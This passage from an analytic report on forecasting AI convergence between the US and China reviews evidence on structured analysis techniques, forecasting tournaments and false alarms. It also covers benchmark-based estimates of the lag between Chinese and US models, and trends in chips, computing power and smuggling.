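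Everyone received the same puzzle. A man belongs to one of four fictional tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew twelve facts about him, such as his language, and how common each fact was in every tribe. By Bayes' rule, the tribe that makes up 30% of the population is the most likely, at 46%, followed by the largest tribe, at 31%.

| | Used the grid | No set method |
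|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of which facts were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Final answer matched their own earlier scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Accuracy was nearly the same, at 36% and 33%, and guessing at random would have given 25%. But the groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points worse with the grid to 29 points better. The other rows are more informative. The grid did make people think about diagnostic value and test their conclusions, as its supporters hoped. It also seems to have led them to ignore base rates, and nine of the 25 reached a conclusion their own grid did not support.

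Only five of the trained analysts followed the method's central rule, which is to count evidence against each hypothesis and ignore evidence for it. Most added up both, which was arguably more sensible because it used all the information. Dhami and colleagues point out that agencies also depart from the method. In one handbook, the UK's defence ministry instructs analysts to consider how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, as Bayes' rule requires, but then to add up scores from 0 to 4 instead of multiplying probabilities.

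*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that the same 50 people gave and found that the grid users were slightly less accurate. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they should not count as two independent findings against the grid.

Karvetski and Mandel tested the grid with vague words instead of exact percentages, which real analysts may not receive. They gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six graffiti cases with informants of mixed reliability. The cases had no correct answer, so instead of scoring accuracy, they asked each participant beforehand what "likely" or "fairly reliable" meant as a probability, and checked whether the later judgements followed from those answers. The grid gave no advantage on any measure. Participants with and without it gave probabilities that added up to more than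 100%, and changed their minds less than their own numbers implied. Grid users also treated nearly uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side.

Karvetski and Mandel also summarise other studies of the grid. In a 2019 experiment using an intelligence scenario, Martha Whitesmith found that the grid reduced neither confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In another study, people using the grid rated two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and the error was worse when the overlap was more obvious.

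The favourable evidence is older and weaker. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported a study with 24 participants. The grid reduced confirmation bias among participants with no analysis experience but not among experienced analysts, who showed less of it to begin with. Robert Folker, a US military analyst, had earlier found that analysts trained in hypothesis testing gave more correct answers, but his groups were also small.

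Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018), in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, explain why such techniques might do harm. Most biases have an opposite, so a technique that makes overconfident people doubt themselves may make cautious people too cautious, and agencies do not measure whether a technique overcorrects. Breaking a problem into dozens of small ratings may also add random error, because each rating is another chance to be inconsistent. The tribe puzzle supports this, since only one of the 25 grid users applied a scoring rule consistently across all the evidence.

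An AI warning team therefore has little reason to base its conclusions on the grid's totals. It still seems worthwhile to write down the rival hypotheses and test which items the conclusion depends on, and neither step requires the scoring.

### The untested indicator list

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether analysts given an indicator list warn earlier or more accurately than analysts without one. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that structured techniques in general had received little systematic evaluation. Nobody knows how many items a list should have, whether a list makes people miss signs that are not on it, or whether analysts give too much weight to the number of items ticked.

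The closest evidence comes from the last step of the tribe puzzle, in which 18 of the 25 grid users suggested a total of 68 future indicators. Dhami and colleagues classed 22 as likely to support the analyst's conclusion and 19 as likely to contradict it. The other 27, or two-fifths, could do either depending on circumstances, even though the grid users had been trained in diagnostic value and the puzzle gave exact numbers. Once such an indicator had occurred, an analyst could interpret it to suit any theory. Analysts could identify many of these indicators before adding them to a list by writing down how they would interpret each one, with a likelihood ratio for each future.

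### Forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015 the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events. The organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

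The Good Judgment Project, which won a geopolitical forecasting tournament, randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. The training taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Working in teams also helped, as did putting the best 2% of forecasters together in elite teams (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

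Combining forecasts also helps. The project averaged its members' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moved the result away from 50%. The last step makes sense when each person knows only part of what the group knows, because an average of their cautious forecasts is then too cautious.

A similar method improved the answers to the tribe puzzle. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This reduced the error by 61%, with no extra training or evidence. Averaging removes errors that differ between people, but not errors that they share. It would have done little to help Israeli intelligence in September 1973, when most of those involved trusted the same assumption.

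These results are much stronger than anything available for the grid, because the questions were real and nobody knew the answers. They show how to improve the judgment of people who read indicators, but not which indicators to choose.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes that agencies combine forecasting with scenario planning and their other existing techniques, but it does not report a trial. AI also lacks the long record that made forecasting tournaments informative. Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting has too few resolved forecasts to check whether its forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

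### From scenarios to questions

Tournament questions close within months, but the futures that worry governments may take years to unfold. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, suggest linking the two with question clusters. Planners write several scenarios, then derive from each a set of short-term questions whose answers would show which scenario is becoming more likely. Any one answer is weak evidence, but a dozen that favour the same scenario are stronger, provided the questions do not all measure the same thing.

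Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried using crowd forecasts as warnings on Foretell, a public forecasting site it launched in 2020. In the method described in *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), experts name the forces that would make a scenario more or less likely, and analysts find a measurable statistic for each. The crowd forecasts each statistic, and analysts compare the forecast with a simple continuation of the past trend. If the crowd is right, a gap between the two gives a warning before the statistic moves. But the link between the statistics and the scenario still depends on expert opinion, and even a good Brier score (a measure of forecast accuracy) on every question would not show that the link was sound.

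The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure that link. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) about which events would most change their minds about the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it did not.

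From such answers one can calculate a question's value of information, or how much its answer should be expected to change the forecast. A simple version takes the squared change in the forecast after each answer, weighted by the chance of that answer:

V = P(yes) × [P(A | yes) − P(A)]² + P(no) × [P(A | no) − P(A)]²

The maximum is P(A) × [1 − P(A)], the value of a question that settles A completely.

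Suppose, with invented numbers, that convergence has a 20% chance, so the maximum V is 0.16. One question is whether a Chinese model will come within three months of the frontier on a held-out test by next June. "Yes" has a 25% chance and would raise the forecast to 50%, while "no" would lower it to 10%. V is 0.03, or 19% of the maximum. Another question is whether a government will prove a major theft of model parameters. "Yes" has only a 2% chance and would raise the forecast to 69%, while "no" would lower it to 19%. V is about 0.005, or 3% of the maximum. The test question therefore deserves more of a small team's time, even though the theft would be more dramatic news.

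Among questions due to resolve in 2030, the Institute's were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. That ratio is uncertain because eight people did the scoring. The score measures how far forecasters expect to change their minds, so a useless question can score well if they misunderstand how an event relates to the outcome. A question that is informative about extinction may also be uninformative about China's lag, so anyone building an indicator system for AI diffusion would need to repeat the exercise with outcomes relevant to diffusion.

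Value of information also does not measure what anyone can do with the answer. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official cannot learn from a 20% forecast whether a particular policy would change that figure. They recommend asking for forecasts under different policies. For export controls, forecasters would estimate the chance of convergence with and without tighter rules.

### How much false alarms cost

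A system that warns early will often be wrong, and people may then stop listening to it. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from weather warnings.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had people decide over many simulated nights whether to treat a town's roads against ice. A computer advised them, giving some participants more false alarms than others. More false alarms made people less likely to follow the advice, but the effect was small, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. People who were also given the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

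Field data suggest a larger effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. It used the share of warnings that no tornado followed, which differs from the false-alarm rate in signal detection theory. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more. The study could not assign false alarms at random, so other differences between the areas may explain some of this effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of residents of the south-eastern United States, did not find the expected fall in protective action and concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown.

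The cry-wolf effect is probably real but modest. It would justify some restraint in public warnings about AI, but not staying silent until the evidence is overwhelming. Publishing a probability with each warning takes little effort and has experimental support. However, these studies followed the public, while a warning about AI goes mainly to a few officials, who may remember who was wrong last time, as Elazar's colleagues did after May 1973.

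### A trial closer to the real problem

The experiments leave out most of what made Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War hard to foresee. Participants, often students or paid volunteers, worked for a few hours at most and were given a list of hypotheses. Real analysts spend months on a question, become attached to a view and have to persuade superiors. They also face adversaries who may learn which signs they follow and change their behaviour to deceive them, which the weather systems and fictional tribes in the experiments did not do. In the tribe puzzle, the captive had even taken a truth serum. The tournaments used real events and lasted for years, but forecasters only had to answer set questions, not notice when those were the wrong questions to ask.

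A fairer test of indicator lists would not be expensive. An agency could randomly divide forty analysts into two groups, give both the same monthly news about AI developers, and give one group a list with likelihood ratios written in advance. Both groups would forecast the lag and the next open-weight releases every month for a year. A separate team would add misleading reports, as an adversary might, and the organisers would reveal them at the end. Frequent model releases would provide dozens of outcomes, whereas the war that the CIA's analysts were watching for never happened. Even this trial might contain no sudden reversal, so it would be a better test of how well a list tracks ordinary change than of how well it warns of a shock.

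## Measurements of the gap between leading and following models

Test scores are the most direct evidence about who leads in AI, and testers publish new ones every few weeks. In 2026, their estimates of how far the best Chinese or downloadable models trailed the leading models ranged from just over one month to about ten months. Testers define the lag differently and emphasize different skills, so two groups can publish conflicting figures without either being wrong. Random error explains little of the spread.

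### Three ways to compute a lag

The lag defined at the start is a backward gap, which is the age of the leading model that the follower now matches. The forward gap is the time a follower will need to match today's leader. Nobody can observe the forward gap until the match happens, so any current figure for it is a forecast.

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so it is ambiguous which US model a Chinese model "matches". An analyst can report the ages of the US models just below and just above the Chinese one, or fit a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. A trend line smooths out lucky releases, but it also delays detection of a sudden break, which a warning system needs to catch.

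Suppose both countries improve along straight lines, the leader by b points a year and the follower by d, and the leader is G points ahead. Then:

backward gap = G ÷ b

forward gap = G ÷ d

With G = 8, b = 16 and d = 12, the backward gap is six months and the forward gap is eight. A gap can grow in points while it shrinks in months, so people who disagree about whether it is widening are sometimes using different units. For example, if the leader speeds up to 24 points a year and pulls 10 points ahead, the backward gap eventually settles at five months.

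scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked through these measures for Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. The article uses two indexes that combine many tests into one score.

| Index | Lag behind the nearest US models | Lag between trend lines | If the trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months | China overtakes in late 2027 |
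| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months | China does not catch up |

Under the thresholds used here, the first row indicates convergence and the second a steady lag, though both cover the same model in the same week. The first index puts 58% of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong, and its makers chose those weights by hand. Epoch AI's index estimates each test's difficulty from the data, which makes it the better guide to general ability, though the first index may be closer to what paying customers notice.

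To measure the forward gap, scaling01 estimated the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and its rival Z.ai reach it at the end of December 2026, so the first check on the forecast is weeks away.

### Item response theory

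Examiners use item response theory to compare students who sat different papers. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When a model's ability equals a test item's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units to 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Models don't all need to be given the same tests, as long as their sets of tests overlap enough to link them.

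CAISI scales its ratings so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026 it rated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. For a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, these ratings imply a 76% chance of success for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. But for an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 96% of the time, the chances are 98.7% and 99.7%. When a test is easy for every model, a large difference in ability makes almost no difference to the scores, an effect called saturation.

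The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability and that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Epoch AI's index relaxes the second assumption by giving each benchmark its own slope. Both methods keep the first assumption, which is more doubtful. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a rating in between, which describes neither ability well.

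### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with test results that, by CAISI's reading, put it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI then ran nine benchmarks of its own choosing and found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick tests on which V4 Pro did badly.

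| Test | Skill | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
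| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The top three rows account for nearly all of the extra lag. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on each, and DeepSeek's report included none of the three. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests.

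Nine tests are too few to tell whether V4 Pro's results reflect contamination, meaning that test questions have leaked into the training data, or a weakness at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The two software tests partly support contamination, since V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public one and 16 behind on the secret one. But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, and this counts against contamination. Developers can also tune a model to the style of a public test without having seen its answers.

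DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI inferred the two-month lag from the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish; DeepSeek did not claim it. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by less than the headline figures suggest.

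CAISI's figure is open to criticism too. It gives five domains equal weight, but two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, contained only one test each. As a result, the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst carry about half the weight. scaling01 criticises the Artificial Analysis index for using hand-picked weights, and the same objection applies here, though less strongly. CAISI also estimated the cyber score from a subset of the challenges. It averages ARC-AGI-2 results differently from the test's owner, so its scores are not directly comparable with the official ones.

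Statistical error affects the estimated lag much less. The rating of 800 has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 was also near 800, the US frontier gained about 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or 54 a month, so 28 points is roughly two weeks of progress. Leaving out one domain could change the estimate by more than that.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cyber skills, giving lags of six and four months. The overall lag is shorter than the eight months found for V4 Pro, but the difference might reflect only a change in tests. The GLM-5.2 suite left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done worst, and added a test of writing exploits. Scores on PortBench, a held-out test that both models took, show no sign of catching up: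 GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, with standard errors of about 5 points.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI had seen the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi scored 93% on the Stanford mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but only 51% on one of the cyber tests, where GPT-5 scored 66%. For at least a year, Chinese models have looked level with US models in mathematics and well behind them in hacking.

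Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarise CAISI's May chart as showing a gap that grows over time. The chart's straight trend lines do move apart when the gap is measured in points, but the gap in months can stay at eight while the leader accelerates.

### Other measurements

Epoch AI publishes two series based on its general index, one comparing Chinese with US models since 2023 and the other comparing open-weight with closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute measures cyber skills, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is its first public estimate of the open-weight lag. News reports usually give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) both cite figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, and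 the second adds one from Stanford University's AI Index.

| Measurement | What it compares | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to end of 2025 | China and US | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, V4 Pro, April 2026 | China and US | General, partly held-out | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | China and US | General, partly held-out | 6 months |
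| Seventeen benchmarks, 2026 | Open and closed | Public / private | 4 to 6 / 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed | Cyber | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford, March 2026 | China and US | Leaderboard | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, autumn 2026 | China and US | Leaderboard | About 3% |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. In its open-closed series, Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores and recalculates every model's rating. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model rates higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best-estimate rating had to be higher, the measured lag would be six months instead of four. The 5% rule also makes the lag look shorter when scores are noisier, because open models can reach the threshold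 more easily.

Epoch AI's US-China series uses a stricter rule, requiring a score within one point. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The average therefore includes a period when China had barely begun to compete, and it describes the last three years better than the present gap.

China's best models were still open in spring 2026, so comparing open and closed models was a fair proxy for comparing Chinese and US models. In Epoch AI's data for May, the downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored 152, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only as a service, scored 149.

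#### Public and private questions

Open models are 8 to 10 months behind the leading models on private benchmarks, about twice the gap on public ones. Training on leaked questions or tuning models to well-known tests would produce this difference. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 appeared, and have grown since.

The private figure could be somewhat too large. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often send them to outside companies that host the Chinese model rather than to the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower the model's scores. CAISI avoids this problem by running downloaded models on servers it rents. It first reproduced the developers' published results on at least one test to check that the models were running correctly.

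#### Percentages

A gap of 3% can be weak evidence of convergence, because gaps can vary widely between tests. On average, V4 Pro was 4% behind GPT-5.5 on the five science and mathematics tests in CAISI's table and 37% behind on the other four. The first average alone would not have shown that V4 Pro was eight months behind on the whole suite.

Percentages of ratings are a worse measure of the gap, because a rating scale has no natural zero. V4 Pro's rating of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every rating, the formula's predictions would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 20%.

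The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from about 15% in early 2026 to 9% in May, 6% in June and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. This reflects some improvement, but the series can't show whether Chinese developers gained months on the frontier or both sides approached the top of the scale. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months, and Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, who sees weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. The weaknesses Yu names are similar to the top entries in CAISI's table.

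#### Which task, and how much of it

Within cyber security, the lag depends on the length of the task. AISI gave models 70 short problems and found that GLM-5.2 matched US models released four months earlier. It also tested them in a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short problems.

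Kimi K3 had almost matched the leading models on one index but did much worse in these tests. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. In another test, models had to produce working exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best US models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

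Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while leading US models completed it six or seven times. A Chinese model can therefore carry out the attack, but not reliably. Defenders should probably care more about whether a model can succeed at all than about how reliably it does, since an attacker can try again. Average performance is more informative for judging which models lead.

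The amount of computation that testers allow can affect results more than the choice of model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models could handle. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. That increase is equivalent to ten months of progress at the doubling time of 5.7 months that the study measured. The study also estimated that open models lagged by 5.7 months, so testing open and closed models under different limits could create or erase the gap.

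Elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the best performance out of a model, has smaller effects. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and reports that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI did no special tuning for open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Repeating a test can also change the result. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the Chrome exploits in its own report, and the joint assessment two weeks later gives 24%.

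### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures compare models that somebody outside the laboratory could use. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too small because leading closed laboratories sometimes keep their most capable models back, for reasons of safety or business. scaling01 suspects that this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up. (Distillation from US models is another possible cause.)

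Let L be the true lag, measured between the dates when each side finished a model of a given strength. If the US developer waits a time U before release and the Chinese developer waits a time C, then:

measured lag = L − U + C

Suppose Chinese models truly lag US models by six months, and US developers wait one month before releasing a model while Chinese developers release theirs at once. Outsiders who compare release dates would measure a lag of five months. If the true lag later grows to eight months but US developers now wait five months before release, outsiders would measure three months and report that the gap is narrowing, even though it has grown.

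These delays are long enough to affect the measured gap. Some version of Mythos Preview was available to Anthropic's staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index, launched on 9 June, three and a half months after staff had access to Mythos Preview. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If OpenAI and Google did the same, the highest score by a public US model would stop rising, and the first Chinese model to beat it would appear to take the lead even if US laboratories had better unreleased models.

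An observer can correct for part of this. Developers' safety documents sometimes give the date staff first used a model, which is better than the launch date for computing a lag. Government testers see some models in unusual configurations. CAISI ran Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards switched off, and the model scored 80% on PortBench, nearly twice GLM-5.2's result. But outsiders have no comparable view of what Chinese laboratories are holding back. The value of C is usually a guess, and if C rose, the measured lag would be too long instead of too short.

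### How large a change is real

The backward gap on a CAISI-style suite is the best of these measurements for telling whether the lead is widening, steady or shrinking, provided the suite is fixed in advance, partly held out, and run with the same token limits for both sides. Leaderboard percentages are close to useless here because a small percentage gap is likely whether the lag is two months or eight. Epoch AI's general index is a good second source because it is updated more often and covers more models, but the lag should be calculated from its best estimates rather than from plausible ties.

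Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of the error in these measurements. scaling01 calculated the score as 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's May figures, that interval runs from about the level of GPT-5.2, which was seven months old when Kimi K3 appeared, to about the level of GPT-5.5, which was not quite three months old. A single measurement of the gap is therefore uncertain by about two months either way, and two independent measurements would have to differ by about three months (2 × √2) before chance became an unlikely explanation. A slightly smaller difference might be enough if the suite is unchanged, because the measurements share some of their errors, but even three months may not be enough if the suite has changed.

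None of the 2026 changes in the gap, measured in months, passes this test. The midpoint of AISI's cyber range fell by two and a half months, but Epoch AI's later cyber estimate is near the top of AISI's new range. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but the tests it used also changed. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models rose from three months to four, or from about 7 index points to 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the newer figure.

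Given the same margin, a measured lag of eight months is well within the range for a steady lag. To be reasonably confident, an observer would need a reading of about two months or less to call it convergence, or 14 months or more to call it a widening lead. These thresholds apply to the reading after any known difference in release delays has been added.

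## Chips, computing power and training efficiency as early signs

Before anyone can test a model, its developer must obtain chips, install them and spend months training the model on them. Outsiders can track much of this work, so officials who need a year's warning have to look at these inputs as well as test scores. The delays below are working estimates, and some of the steps overlap.

| Step | Usual delay | What an outsider can follow |
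|---|---|---|
| Plan and build a data centre | 1 to 2 years | Power contracts, satellite photographs |
| Make the chips and their memory | 4 to 6 months | Factory output, suppliers' accounts |
| License and ship them | Weeks, or a year in a dispute | Customs records |
| Install and debug them | 1 to 3 months | Very little |
| Run experiments and train a model | 3 to 9 months | Very little |
| Test and release the model | 1 to 4 months | Dated safety documents |

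Licensing is the hardest step to predict. In December 2025, the US announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for export there (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Almost a year later, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing had let several large internet companies import roughly 10,000 each but had not approved large-scale imports.

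A developer that rents chips abroad skips the first four steps. It can gain or lose access within days, so a change in rental rules affects models much sooner than a new chip factory does.

### Shares of the world's AI computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of AI computing power acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips it makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the US share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. Epoch AI can work mainly from customs records because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips.

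Other estimates of the ratio differ. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. A Chinese academician quoted by Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, gives the US and Chinese shares as 46% and 21%, only about two to one, but he was referring to computing capacity in general. An analyst should stick to one series, because switching between them could look like a dramatic change in the ratio.

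These ratios are a poor guide to the lag. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold advantage equals about 25 months of growth and a ninefold advantage about 29 months, yet Chinese models trail by well under a year.

Part of the explanation is that companies, rather than countries, train models. OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five US developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Parrack estimates that one leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart.

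### Huawei's output

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's strongest chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor, as the bottleneck. The 2028 forecast could therefore be badly wrong if Chinese memory makers improve faster than expected, so their output is worth tracking separately.

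Huawei's revenue figures look more favourable. The company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). That is 60% growth, while the computing power sold worldwide grows by 150%. Huawei's share of that computing power would fall unless each dollar spent on its chips bought over 50% more computing power than the year before.

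Counts of finished chips can also overstate training capacity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and badly documented, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes a delay in training DeepSeek's next model to Huawei chips. A near-frontier model trained on schedule and entirely on Chinese chips would be much stronger evidence of convergence than another chip factory.

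### Imports, licensed and smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents, but the total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million from uncertainty about smuggling alone. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) mentions another estimate, of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. It counts chips instead of computing power and covers a shorter period, so the two estimates may well be consistent.

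Smuggling sometimes shows up as a mismatch between two countries' trade records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz documents that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade records also differ for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so a sudden change in the mismatch is more informative than its size. Smugglers can also change routes to avoid detection once they read the analysis.

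The Hong Kong stockpile is easier to interpret. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would increase China's end-of-2025 total by nearly a third. If Beijing lets them in, the first models trained on them would probably appear 5 to 16 months later, based on the steps in the first table.

### Spending

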